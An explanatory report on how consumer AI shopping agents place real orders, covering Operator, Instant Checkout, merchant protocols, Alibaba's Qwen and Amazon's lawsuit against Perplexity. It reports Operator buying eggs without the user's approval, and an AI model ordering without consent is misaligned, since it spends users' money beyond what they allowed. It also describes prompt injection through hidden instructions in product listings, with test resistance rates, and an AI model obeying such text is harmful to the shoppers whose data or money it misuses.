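# How consumer AI agents place real grocery, delivery and retail orders

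## How an AI agent turns a request into a delivery

A shopping agent is an AI system that makes a purchase or booking for a user, while an ordinary chatbot only recommends one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an early agent called Operator in January 2025, and Perplexity, Amazon, Google and Meta have their own. The orders cost real money, and when they are for goods, someone delivers them to a door.

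A user might type "order me a dozen large eggs for this afternoon". This request leaves out the shop, the address, the highest acceptable price and what to do if the eggs are out of stock. The agent, the user or the shop's staff will have to settle all of these details before the eggs arrive.

### From the request to the order page

The most general kind of shopping agent is a computer-use agent, which uses a website as a person does, by reading the screen and clicking, typing and scrolling. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the technical announcement of the model inside Operator, describes a loop. The software takes a screenshot of the browser and adds it to the model's context, the text and images on which the model bases its next output. The model reasons in writing about this and earlier screenshots, then produces an action such as a click or a few typed words. The software performs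 the action and takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or requests input from the user.

For the eggs, the first screenshot might show a grocery site with an empty address box. The model returns a click on the box and the text of the address. The next screenshot shows the shops that deliver there, and the model returns a click on one of them. The agent then clicks the search field, types "eggs", scrolls through cartons of various sizes and prices, clicks the button that adds one to the cart, and opens the cart. The whole process may take a dozen or more cycles. If the agent misreads a page, for example by mistaking a half-dozen carton for a full dozen, the wrong item appears on the order page.

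The model controls the browser only through a separate program. In OpenAI's current developer guide, the model can return a short list of structured actions, such as a left click 405 pixels across and 157 down followed by typing a word, and the program turns that list into mouse and keyboard input. If the program shrinks the screenshot, it also has to convert the coordinates back, or the click will miss the button. The guide also warns developers that a "completed" status on such a list means the model has finished writing it, but nothing has happened in the shop yet. Google gives developers similar instructions for its own computer-use model.

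Newer agents sometimes operate a page by writing a short script instead of choosing one click at a time. OpenAI recommends this method for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. One script can hold several actions, a loop, or a condition such as "if the large eggs are out of stock, open the next result". This saves round trips, but the model checks the page less often, and OpenAI still recommends taking a fresh screenshot after each short group of actions.

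Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* shows how badly the loop can go when it starts from the wrong facts. On Operator's first day, the columnist asked it to help him buy groceries on Instacart, an American service that delivers from local shops. Operator began searching for milk in Des Moines, Iowa. When he told it to use a shop in San Francisco, it tried to enter the shop's address as the delivery address. He eventually took control, logged in and picked his usual shop, and Operator could then add the items he named. It took 15 minutes to get six bananas, a 12-pack of seltzer and a package of raspberries into the cart.

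That was one afternoon with a first release, so it is poor evidence about agents nearly two years later. The problem arose because Operator ran in its own remote browser, where nobody had logged in and no site had a saved address. Any agent that starts in a fresh browser still has this problem until someone gives it an account or the missing details.

The wording of a request also affects how well the agent does. OpenAI published a few trials of the January 2025 model, mostly with ten attempts per task. The model correctly entered a grocery list into a to-do app in all ten attempts. It found a London concert hall that met the request in eight of ten attempts when the prompt spelled out the hours and pointed to the site's filters, but in only three of ten when the prompt gave less detail. OpenAI picked these very small samples itself, so the exact rates mean little, though the gap between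 the two concert-hall prompts is large.

### Where the user comes in, and what the page can do

An agent that reaches the checkout still needs a way to pay and the user's consent. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes how Operator handles each. In takeover mode, the user temporarily controls the agent's browser, for instance to type a password or card number or to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out). OpenAI said that Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user typed in this mode.

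A confirmation step requires the agent to get the user's approval before an action such as submitting an order. For a grocery order, the user would see the items, the delivery fee and the total, and then agree or refuse. OpenAI trained Operator to pause for approval, but this training doesn't block it from ordering without approval. In February 2025, Operator bought a dozen eggs for a Washington Post columnist without pausing for approval. An unapproved purchase is an order the agent places without the approval the user expected to give.

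The model reads everything on the shop's page, which exposes the agent to prompt injection. This is text planted in a page or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. A seller could hide a line in an egg listing that instructs visiting agents to add a second carton or type the customer's phone number into a form. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report on Operator's successor, gives results for a set of planted instructions based on what the company's testers found while attacking the system. When using its visual browser, the new agent ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of cases, compared with 82% and 89% for Operator's two successive models.

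The agent resisted only 67% of attacks that required it to fetch private data, compared with 75% for the later Operator model. These tests covered the model alone. The product also had monitoring software and confirmation steps, so attacks should succeed less often against customers, but the card does not give a figure.

### From the order page to the doorstep

When the user approves the eggs and the agent clicks the order button, the shop's server receives much the same data as it would from any customer: the items, the address, the delivery slot and the payment details. The shop's software checks stock and price, then sends the charge to the card network and the bank for authorisation. Fraud-detection software may flag the order.

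An approval does not complete an order. Users of OpenAI's payment feature still need the merchant's confirmation, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026). OpenAI also warns that fraud systems may flag legitimate agent purchases, leading to declines or cancellations, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). OpenAI's developer guide accordingly advises checking the actual outcome instead of trusting the model's closing message. Otherwise, an agent could report that an order is on its way after the bank has refused the card.

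From here people do most of the work. On a service like Instacart, software offers the job through a phone app to a picker, usually an independent contractor. In this respect Instacart is a gig marketplace, where people are hired for single tasks such as delivery, errands or repairs. The picker finds the carton, may open it to check for cracks, and suggests medium eggs if the large ones have run out. That question goes to the customer's account with the shop, where a user who left everything to an agent may not see it. The picker often also delivers the order. At a big online retailer, machines bring shelves to a warehouse worker and a separate driver takes the van, but a person generally still carries the order the last few metres to the doorstep.

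Software searches, fills in forms, authorises the card and dispatches the order, and it usually proposes the product. People approve the purchase, pick the items and drive them to the customer. The agent is new only at the ordering stage. The picker sees an ordinary order for a dozen eggs, and the carton and route are the same whether a person or an agent placed it.

### Three routes to a purchase

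So far the agent has ordered through the shop's own web pages. The user needs an account or an address, a means of payment, and has to deal with passwords. In principle the merchant doesn't have to do anything, which is the main appeal of this method. OpenAI presented Operator as able to act on the web without custom integrations, meaning that shops don't have to build a software connection for it.

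In practice, the merchant has to give the agent access to its site. Platformer reported in January 2025 that another tester often couldn't use Operator on sites because they had blocked OpenAI. By November 2026, OpenAI was asking shops to set their firewalls to recognise Web Bot Auth, which lets a bot sign its requests so that a site can tell who sent them. Some merchants refuse access. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon blocked Meta's agent in September 2026.

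Integrated checkout sends a purchase to the merchant through an agreed software interface, so the agent has no web pages to navigate or buttons to misread. The best-known attempt was OpenAI's Instant Checkout of September 2025. According to OpenAI's announcement, as reported in The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut*, the user tapped "Buy" inside the chat and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details. ChatGPT then sent these to the merchant's system using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a shared format that OpenAI had developed with the payments company Stripe. The merchant accepted or declined the order and, if it accepted, took payment through its existing provider and shipped the goods.

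The user needed little more than a card. A payment token replaced the real card number, keeping it hidden, and worked only for a specific amount at a specific merchant. OpenAI claimed that merchants already using Stripe could enable agent payments with as little as one line of code, while others had to adopt either a Stripe interface or the protocol's own payment specification. Merchants also paid a fee on each completed sale.

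In return, the shop stayed the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for a sale, including charges, refunds and returns. Stripe promised merchants full control over what they sold and how they fulfilled orders. Better ranking may have been another incentive. OpenAI said ChatGPT did not favor Instant Checkout items in its product results, but it also said that when several merchants sold the same product, one factor in ranking them was whether they had enabled Instant Checkout.

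At launch, Instant Checkout covered only single-item purchases from American sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for crafts and vintage goods, with over a million Shopify shops to be added later. Even if a grocer had joined, a shopper could not have bought eggs and milk in one order. OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026. Fortune (2026) attributes this to errors in the process and to the fee, which kept many merchants away. Those problems concern one product and its fee, and they do not show that ordering groceries through a software connection works worse than having an agent use screenshots.

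A retailer can also build the agent itself, as Amazon did with Alexa for Shopping. The user of a grocer's own assistant already has an account there, with a saved address and card and perhaps a record of the eggs they last bought. The retailer has to build and run the assistant, but it has no outside bot to identify. The user loses the comparison between shops, since a retailer's assistant has no obvious reason to mention that the eggs are cheaper at another shop.

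Amazon's Buy for Me, which the company began testing in April 2025, is both a retailer's assistant and an outside agent. When Amazon does not stock an item, the customer can use Buy for Me in Amazon's app to order it from another brand's website.

OpenAI's newest agents, called dots, also use more than one route. Each dot is an assistant that keeps working in the background and has its own browser. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can order groceries through Instacart or dinner from DoorDash using plugins, which are software connections to a particular service, and OpenAI is working with website providers so that dots can use a remote computer on sites without plugins. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* notes that a business can build a plugin that lets agents check availability or manage a cart. A dot may therefore order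 the dozen eggs through a plugin at one shop and by clicking through the website at another, without the user choosing the method.

### Products since January 2025

Few of these products have kept their name or form for long. Four months after launching Operator, OpenAI announced a new underlying model for it on 23 May (OpenAI, 2025), then folded it into ChatGPT agent on 17 July. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent Can Create Your Spreadsheets and Presentations* (Crouse, 2025) describes a demonstration in which the new agent helped a business owner order 500 stickers. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now states that this agent "is no longer available" and sends users to ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks, and to a cloud browser.

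OpenAI also decided to discontinue Atlas, the web browser it released in October 2025. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) gives 9 August 2026 as the planned end date and lists Comet, the browser from the AI search company Perplexity, among the alternatives still available.

After Instant Checkout, OpenAI turned to merchants' own apps and product discovery, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026). It returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay once the user has approved the purchase. OpenAI says it eventually wants to offer standing permission, where users approve a class of actions in advance, such as purchases below a certain price. Khaama Press also lists Google, with its Universal Cart, among the companies developing AI shopping and payment services.

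OpenAI released its Dots personal agents to subscribers on its more expensive plans in September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI introduces Dots*. It later extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Meta's Muse was apparently still in use in November, since Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) compares Muse's approval check for each purchase with Wallet's.

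| Launch | Product | What it is, and its last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | OpenAI's computer-use agent; became part of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 (OpenAI) |
| April 2025 | Buy for Me | Amazon's tool for ordering from other brands' sites; began as a test |
| July 2025 | Comet | Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent; available in July 2026 (BGR) |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Operator's successor; no longer available (OpenAI) |
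| September 2025 | Instant Checkout | OpenAI's integrated checkout; retired in March 2026 (Fortune) |
| 2026 | Alexa for Shopping | Amazon's own shopping assistant |
| September 2026 | Muse | Meta's agent; in use in November 2026 (Engadget), though Amazon blocked it from its shop (Bishop) |
| September 2026 | Dots | OpenAI's background agents; available on Plus, Pro and business plans (OpenAI) |
| November 2026 | ChatGPT Wallet | Payment feature for dots; available to Plus and Pro users in the United States (OpenAI) |

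## Partnerships that let agents order from delivery, travel and retail platforms

Agent makers need merchants that will accept their agents' orders. Merchants may want those orders, but they also want to keep their customers and be able to sell them other things. Since January 2025, agent makers and merchants have tried several kinds of agreement. The merchant normally stays responsible for delivery and returns, so the agreements differ mainly in where the customer pays, how much the merchant learns about the customer, and whether the agent maker takes a fee.

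### What Operator's launch partners agreed to

OpenAI named seven collaborators when it launched Operator: DoorDash and Instacart for deliveries, OpenTable for restaurant bookings, Priceline for travel, StubHub for event tickets, Thumbtack for local tradespeople and Uber for rides. Digital Commerce 360 also lists eBay and Etsy as early partners. OpenAI said the collaborations would ensure that Operator "addresses real-world needs while respecting established norms", but did not say what those norms were.

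The companies mostly talked about finding customers. eBay's chief AI officer expected the agent to bring its sellers more buyers, and Etsy hoped shoppers would find unusual items faster. In a later announcement, OpenAI (2025) called Instacart one of the earliest contributors to the Operator preview and said the company had provided feedback. In the launch demonstration, a user uploaded a photo of a handwritten grocery list, and Operator built the order and scheduled the delivery.

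The pause before an order, the refusal of banking tasks and the close supervision on email and financial sites were OpenAI's general safeguards for Operator, and none of these public statements describes a limit that applied only at a partner's shop. OpenAI also pitched the agent to companies that wanted "higher rates of conversion", meaning that a larger share of visits end in a purchase. Judging by the public statements, the partnerships gave Operator access to the partners' sites and gave the partners a way to comment on the agent, though private contracts may have contained more. Access alone had some value, since other sites were already blocking Operator that January.

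Operator bought through the partner's normal web pages, so the partner could still display its promotions and apply its usual returns policy. OpenAI announced no fee. But the partner had no agreed way to send the agent a price or a stock warning.

### Instant Checkout, message by message

Instant Checkout gave merchants that missing channel. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol's developer documentation, sets out what ChatGPT sends and what the merchant's server must return.

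ChatGPT first opens a checkout session by sending the product's ID, the quantity and, if it has one, the delivery address. The merchant's server replies with a complete cart, including the price, any discount, the tax, the delivery options and the total. It can also report that the item is out of stock. The server can't work out delivery without an address, so the customer can't pay until it has one.

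If the user changes something, ChatGPT sends an update, and the server recalculates the figures and returns the whole cart for ChatGPT to display. In the documentation's example, an item costs $3.00 plus $0.30 tax. The server selects the cheapest delivery by default, at $1.00, for a total of $4.30. Switching to express delivery raises the total to $8.30.

When the user presses "Buy", ChatGPT sends the merchant's server the buyer's name and email address, sometimes a phone number, and the payment details with a token in place of the card number. The merchant's usual payment provider attempts the charge. If the charge succeeds, the server creates the order and confirms it. Otherwise it returns an error code, for example because the card was declined, the customer must sign in first, or the bank requires an extra identity check.

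If the connection drops, ChatGPT might not know that a purchase went through and send it again, causing a double order. Each request therefore carries a key that lets the server recognise a repeat and return the first result. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* tells merchants to test this repeat handling before going live, along with a simulated stock shortage and card refusal.

The merchant notifies ChatGPT when it creates the order and when the order's status changes, for example after a refund or a chargeback (a charge that the customer's bank reverses after a dispute). ChatGPT can cancel a session only until the purchase completes. To cancel after that, the customer has to ask the merchant, whose name appears on the card statement as the merchant of record. The protocol allows only one address and one delivery option per session, which is awkward for merchants that ship from several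 warehouses.

OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) offered merchants access to more than 700 million weekly users for a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said its product results were unsponsored, so merchants couldn't pay for a better position. The merchant received the order and the buyer's contact details, but not the conversation that led to the purchase. A seller of running shoes, for example, wouldn't learn that the customer had a bad knee or had considered three other pairs. The merchant also lost the visit to its own site, where it could have suggested socks or shown paid ads. OpenAI could see both the conversation and the purchase, and it didn't have to process returns.

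According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol website, any agent can call a checkout built to the standard, but each merchant decides which agents to accept.

### Etsy, Shopify and the Instacart app

Etsy joined Instant Checkout at its launch in September 2025, with millions of items for sale. The rollout at Shopify, which runs online stores for other businesses, went much more slowly. OpenAI had promised more than a million Shopify merchants. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* cites a report by The Information that only a dozen were live, although Shopify had told Forrester a month earlier that the number was closer to 30 and rising. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that Shopify's president said on 3 March 2026 that around a dozen merchants were selling through AI tools of any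 kind. All of these counts are too small to show how Instant Checkout would have worked across Shopify's millions of merchants.

Instacart instead used an app inside ChatGPT. When OpenAI introduced such apps in October 2025, Grocery Dive reported that Uber, DoorDash, Instacart and Target were among 11 partners due to add theirs later that year. Uber planned to show restaurants and menus in the chat, then send the user to the Uber Eats app to finish the order.

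On 8 December 2025, Instacart launched an app that OpenAI described as the first to offer a checkout within ChatGPT. The user signed in with an Instacart account and asked for, say, apple pie ingredients. With the help of OpenAI's models, the app found the items at local shops and filled a cart. After reviewing the cart, the user could pay without leaving the chat, and Instacart then found a shopper to collect and deliver the groceries.

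Instacart's ChatGPT app suited groceries much better than a button that sold one item at a time. The user could order a whole basket, and Instacart got a signed-in customer instead of a name and an email address. Payment inside ChatGPT doesn't seem to have lasted, though. On 12 March 2026, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) still listed Instacart as the only company with direct checkout in a ChatGPT app. Two weeks later, Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) reported that the app linked to Instacart's website for checkout. Instacart said its own site could account for live stock, prices and substitutions across a large basket, and that only a very small percentage of its orders came directly through AI agents.

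### Why OpenAI gave up the checkout

OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. On 24 March, OpenAI explained in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version had not offered enough flexibility, so merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI worked on helping people find products.

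Daniel Danker, who had praised Operator while he was an executive at Instacart and had since moved to Walmart, told Wired that sales through Instant Checkout were disappointing. Items that Walmart sold inside the chat converted at one-third the rate of items that customers had to click through to its website to buy. Danker said customers feared that buying items one by one would mean getting five boxes instead of one. Many also had other items waiting in their Walmart cart.

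Walmart's figure is the most informative one published, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Walmart offered only some of its products in the chat, and those may have been harder to sell anywhere. Shopifreaks gives a conversion rate of less than 1% for the buy button, against an industry average of 3–4%. That number is secondhand, and it is hard to interpret because a chat has no obvious equivalent of a visit to a shop.

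Etsy didn't see a large volume of sales either, though it valued the visitors it got from ChatGPT's recommendations. This fits a report by The Information, summarised by Modern Retail, that OpenAI's staff found people using ChatGPT to research products but not to buy them. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* adds that OpenAI never built a system to collect state sales taxes, and treats this as a sign of low volume. The lack of a tax system is weak evidence of low volume, because under the protocol the merchant's server calculates the tax.

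Many retailers had also wanted features that the checkout lacked. One senior executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail in October 2025 that the company needed live stock information, coupons, customer data, loyalty points and store pick-up. Marshal Cohen, an adviser at the market research firm Circana, argued that a retailer that sells through someone else's app becomes a supplier of commodities, because it can't show the customer its other products.

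The fee and the loss of control may have kept merchants from joining, and few did. Few people bought even where they could, and Walmart's experience with single-item orders explains that better than the fee or the loss of control does. More merchants would probably have helped only a little.

### What replaced it

OpenAI now separates finding a product from paying for it. Merchants use an extended version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol to send ChatGPT their catalogues and promotions. By 24 March, Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair were sending theirs this way. Shopify sends its merchants' product data automatically, and the customer pays in the merchant's own online store, which opens in a browser within ChatGPT.

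Customers who buy from Shopify merchants through ChatGPT may not leave the app, but the checkout belongs to the merchant. Shopify's publicity can give a different impression. The company told merchants that customers would complete purchases "inside ChatGPT", according to an email described in Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026), and it planned to switch the channel on by default.

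Larger retailers can build their own ChatGPT apps. Walmart's app supports account linking, its loyalty programme and its own payment system, which addresses several complaints about Instant Checkout. Forrester's *Agentic Payments In B2C Commerce* notes that ChatGPT apps can technically take payments, but most merchants with apps seem to send customers to their own sites.

The protocol has continued since OpenAI retreated from Instant Checkout. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists Meta as a creator alongside Stripe and OpenAI, and links to a version dated April 2026. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reports that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners after the retreat.

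ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's November 2026 payment feature, requires less of merchants commercially. The Paypers reports that the agent uses the shop's existing checkout and that the shop keeps control of pricing, returns and customer service. OpenAI doesn't plan to charge transaction fees at first, according to a CNBC report summarised in UA.News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for purchases via AI agents*. The remaining work for merchants is technical. They have to keep their product data current and, as Help Net Security points out, adjust any defences they had tuned to stop automated checkouts.

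### Google's merchant protocol

The Universal Commerce Protocol is Google's counterpart to the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and its basic steps are nearly identical. Shopify's developer documentation lists operations to create, read, update, complete and cancel a checkout.

When the software can't finish an order, the merchant's server can return a status that requires the buyer to step in, along with a link to the merchant's own checkout page, where the buyer completes the purchase. OpenAI's specification for Instant Checkout had error codes for some of the same situations, such as a customer who needed to sign in, but its session statuses included no equivalent hand-off. For a shop with age checks or complicated delivery rules, the link could save a sale that would otherwise be lost. Shopify also limits how much an agent can use these tools, and the limits depend on how the agent identifies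 itself.

OpenAI and Google share many retail partners. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Shopify merchants can sell through both ChatGPT and Gemini while keeping checkout on their own sites. Walmart planned to bring its shopping chatbot, Sparky, to Gemini a month after bringing it to ChatGPT. Gap instead pushed into in-chat checkout, which Axios describes as an early test of whether shoppers will change their habits.

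Retailers evidently don't have to limit themselves to one chatbot, at least while connecting to a second costs them little. Fees may change that. The Keyword predicts that differences in AI channels' fees will influence where merchants concentrate their efforts.

### Alibaba's Qwen, where one group owns the whole chain

Alibaba, the Chinese internet group, had much less to negotiate because it owns the Qwen chatbot and most of the businesses that Qwen orders from. Caixin's *Alibaba Pledges $432 Million in Lunar New Year AI Subsidy War* (2026) lists the marketplaces Taobao and Tmall, the travel site Fliggy, the ticket seller Damai, the grocer Freshippo and the payment service Alipay. The group also has Taobao Flash Sale for quick deliveries. A user can say "help me buy" and Qwen will order food and pay for it without switching apps, according to Oman Observer's *China’s AI freebies are a show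 of fear and greed*. A tea shop that already sells through Taobao Flash Sale doesn't need a separate agreement with an outside agent maker.

On 6 February 2026, Alibaba began a 3-billion-yuan (about $430 million) Lunar New Year promotion for its Qwen app. People who downloaded the app received a 25-yuan coupon (about $3.60) for milk tea or holiday goods on Taobao Flash Sale, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages*. They ordered 10 million milk teas in the first nine hours. The rush overwhelmed Qwen's systems. A photograph in Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026) shows delivery drivers lined up outside a milk-tea shop in Zhengzhou.

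Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen App's CNY Campaign Attracts Over 120 Million Orders* reports more than 120 million orders from 6 to 11 February, or about 20 million a day. Nearly half came from counties and rural areas, and about 1.56 million people aged 60 and over made their first online purchase through the app. By 17 February, more than 130 million people had used Qwen's shopping features and given the "Qwen help me" command over 5 billion times, according to Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). That is almost 40 commands per person, so the command count is a poor measure of purchases.

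The order count is far larger than any that Instant Checkout's partners described, but Alibaba paid for much of it. If the whole 3 billion yuan had gone on those 120 million orders, the subsidy would have been 25 yuan per order, the value of one coupon. The real average was probably lower, because the budget also covered cash gifts and later days of the campaign. Alibaba's figures cover only orders placed during the giveaway. They show that Qwen, the payment system and the couriers could handle orders on this scale after a shaky first day, but not how many people kept ordering through a chatbot once the subsidies ended.

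KrASIA's *Alibaba's latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce* reports that Alibaba's rivals Tencent and Baidu also pledged money for their own AI promotions, with 1 billion yuan from Tencent and 500 million from Baidu. On 14 February, China's market regulator summoned seven large platform companies for talks on fair competition.

Alibaba's ownership of the whole chain removed some obstacles, since it didn't have to persuade outside platforms to accept Qwen. But Alibaba's customers also got a free drink, and nobody has separated the two effects, so the contrast with Instant Checkout can't be attributed to ownership alone.

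### How a merchant might choose

Open access is the easiest option to start with. The merchant lets outside agents use its ordinary website, keeps its own checkout and signs no agreement. Many merchants that would welcome agents may be blocking them by accident. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) checked 555 sites belonging to merchants that two payment processors name as clients. Automated visitors that identified themselves couldn't read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%). The share was 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

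Agents need to see the full price as well as get into the store. In a further check of 330 online stores, the researchers could determine the full price, with all charges, at just 18. An agent with a $50 limit can't safely buy from a shop that shows the delivery fee only at the last step. The study is a pilot, and an agent working in a user's own browser may see more than these declared bots did. Even so, a merchant has little to lose by first publishing a clear total and returns policy, which would also help human customers.

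A software connection makes more sense when agents' orders keep failing on the website. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* lists common problems for agents that use a shop's web pages, including CAPTCHAs, limits on repeated requests and changes to the page layout. A small Shopify store gets much of the benefit of a software connection without doing any work. A grocer has more to build because its connection must handle full baskets and substitutions, so an arrangement that handles one item at a time may not suit it.

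For a retailer with many regular customers, building its own assistant may be the better investment. The assistant can use the customer's loyalty account and recommend other products, and the retailer can sell to the buyer without going through an outside company. A little-known seller would gain less because few people would open its assistant. Some retailers use both their own assistant and an outside one. Walmart has put its assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, and Lowe's has both its own assistant, Mylow, and a ChatGPT app that sends buyers to its website.

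Travel companies have an extra reason to handle bookings themselves. Expedia told Modern Retail that its traffic from AI search is growing fast and converts at a high rate, but that travellers want to book with a brand that will help if something goes wrong. United Airlines has said it will block outside agents from its booking systems, and Amazon doesn't let them buy in its shop, even though it announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026.

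Before paying a fee, a merchant would want to know how many of an agent's orders come from new customers and how many from people who would have bought on the merchant's website anyway. Walmart's conversion rates and Etsy's referral traffic don't measure this. A merchant could find out by offering some products through the agent in only half of its delivery areas and comparing total sales between the two halves.

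## Retailers that block shopping agents, and Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Some retailers don't want orders from outside agents, and Amazon has fought these agents hardest. It sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has a built-in shopping agent. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court ruled for Perplexity. This was the first ruling by such a court on agents that use a website for a customer against the site owner's wishes, but it rested on a narrow point about Comet's design, and the case continues.

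### How a retailer can refuse

The easiest way for a shop to block agents is to forbid them in its terms of use. In early 2026, eBay adopted a user agreement that names "buy-for-me agents" and bars automated ordering without human review unless eBay has given permission. eBay had been one of Operator's early partners a year earlier, so it seems more interested in choosing which agents to admit than in excluding them all.

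A retailer's terms of use bind only the people who agree to them. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon's conditions on agents address the users who deploy them, not a third party like Perplexity. Amazon could close the account of a customer who uses an agent, but that would punish the customer for trying to buy something.

A retailer can also ask the developer to keep its agent off the retailer's site. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping and later broke the agreement. Meta turned down a similar request in September 2026. Even a failed request can help the retailer in court by showing that the developer knew it had no permission.

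Technical blocks take effect immediately, provided the retailer can recognise the agent. Every browser sends a user-agent string, a short line of text that names the software, and a retailer can turn away visitors whose string names an agent. An agent that runs in the customer's own browser and whose string doesn't name it is much harder to detect. It uses the customer's internet address and login, so the retailer has to look for signs such as unusually fast clicking, and will block a human customer if it guesses wrong.

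A lawsuit is slow and expensive, but a court order can stop a developer that gets around a retailer's blocks. *Who's Really At The Keyboard?*, an article by Ballard Spahr lawyers on Mondaq, advises retailers to prepare for a lawsuit by explicitly banning agents in their terms and keeping records of every letter, block and evasion.

### How the dispute over Comet began

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's agent. Amazon says Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon tried technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter, but neither kept Comet out. In November 2025, Amazon sued in a federal court in California.

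Amazon accused Perplexity of secretly entering customers' private accounts and creating security risks. According to *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* in The Indian Express, Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep Amazon's customers from using Comet, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

The case came to depend on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as Chrome or Safari would. Its agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant, follows the same loop of screenshots and actions as Operator, but from the user's computer. The Assistant sends the screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for it to carry out in the browser. The servers never exchange data directly with Amazon.

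### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main US law against hacking. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and a company that suffers enough damage can sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, and that in doing so it obtained information from a protected computer and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon also sued under California's counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), which defines access more broadly.

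The CFAA clearly covers a stranger who guesses a password and copies files, but courts have had more trouble with visitors who break the owner's rules while using a valid login. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter an off-limits part of a computer, such as a restricted folder, but not when they misuse information they were allowed to access. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". Amazon customers' accounts are behind passwords, so *hiQ* didn't settle whether Comet's access to them was authorised.

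Amazon relied instead on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place, and its users had given it permission to use their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power Ventures kept using the accounts. The Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA because the users' permission did not replace Facebook's.

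### The March injunction and the question of permission

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney applied that precedent to Comet and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last while the case continues. Users had given Comet access to their accounts without Amazon's authorization. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation because Perplexity had kept accessing Amazon's systems after the letter and had sent private user data to its own servers. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concludes that once a website forbids agents from entering accounts, an agent that continues may break the law even with the account holder's permission.

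She barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit put her order on hold before it could take effect on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The injunction therefore never kept Comet out of Amazon's shop.

Judge Chesney thought the case was close, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes. Her reasoning was strong on authorisation, because Amazon had very clearly refused permission, but she assumed that Perplexity was the one accessing Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray observe that the *Power Ventures* court made the same assumption about Power Ventures without much analysis.

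### Who entered Amazon's computers

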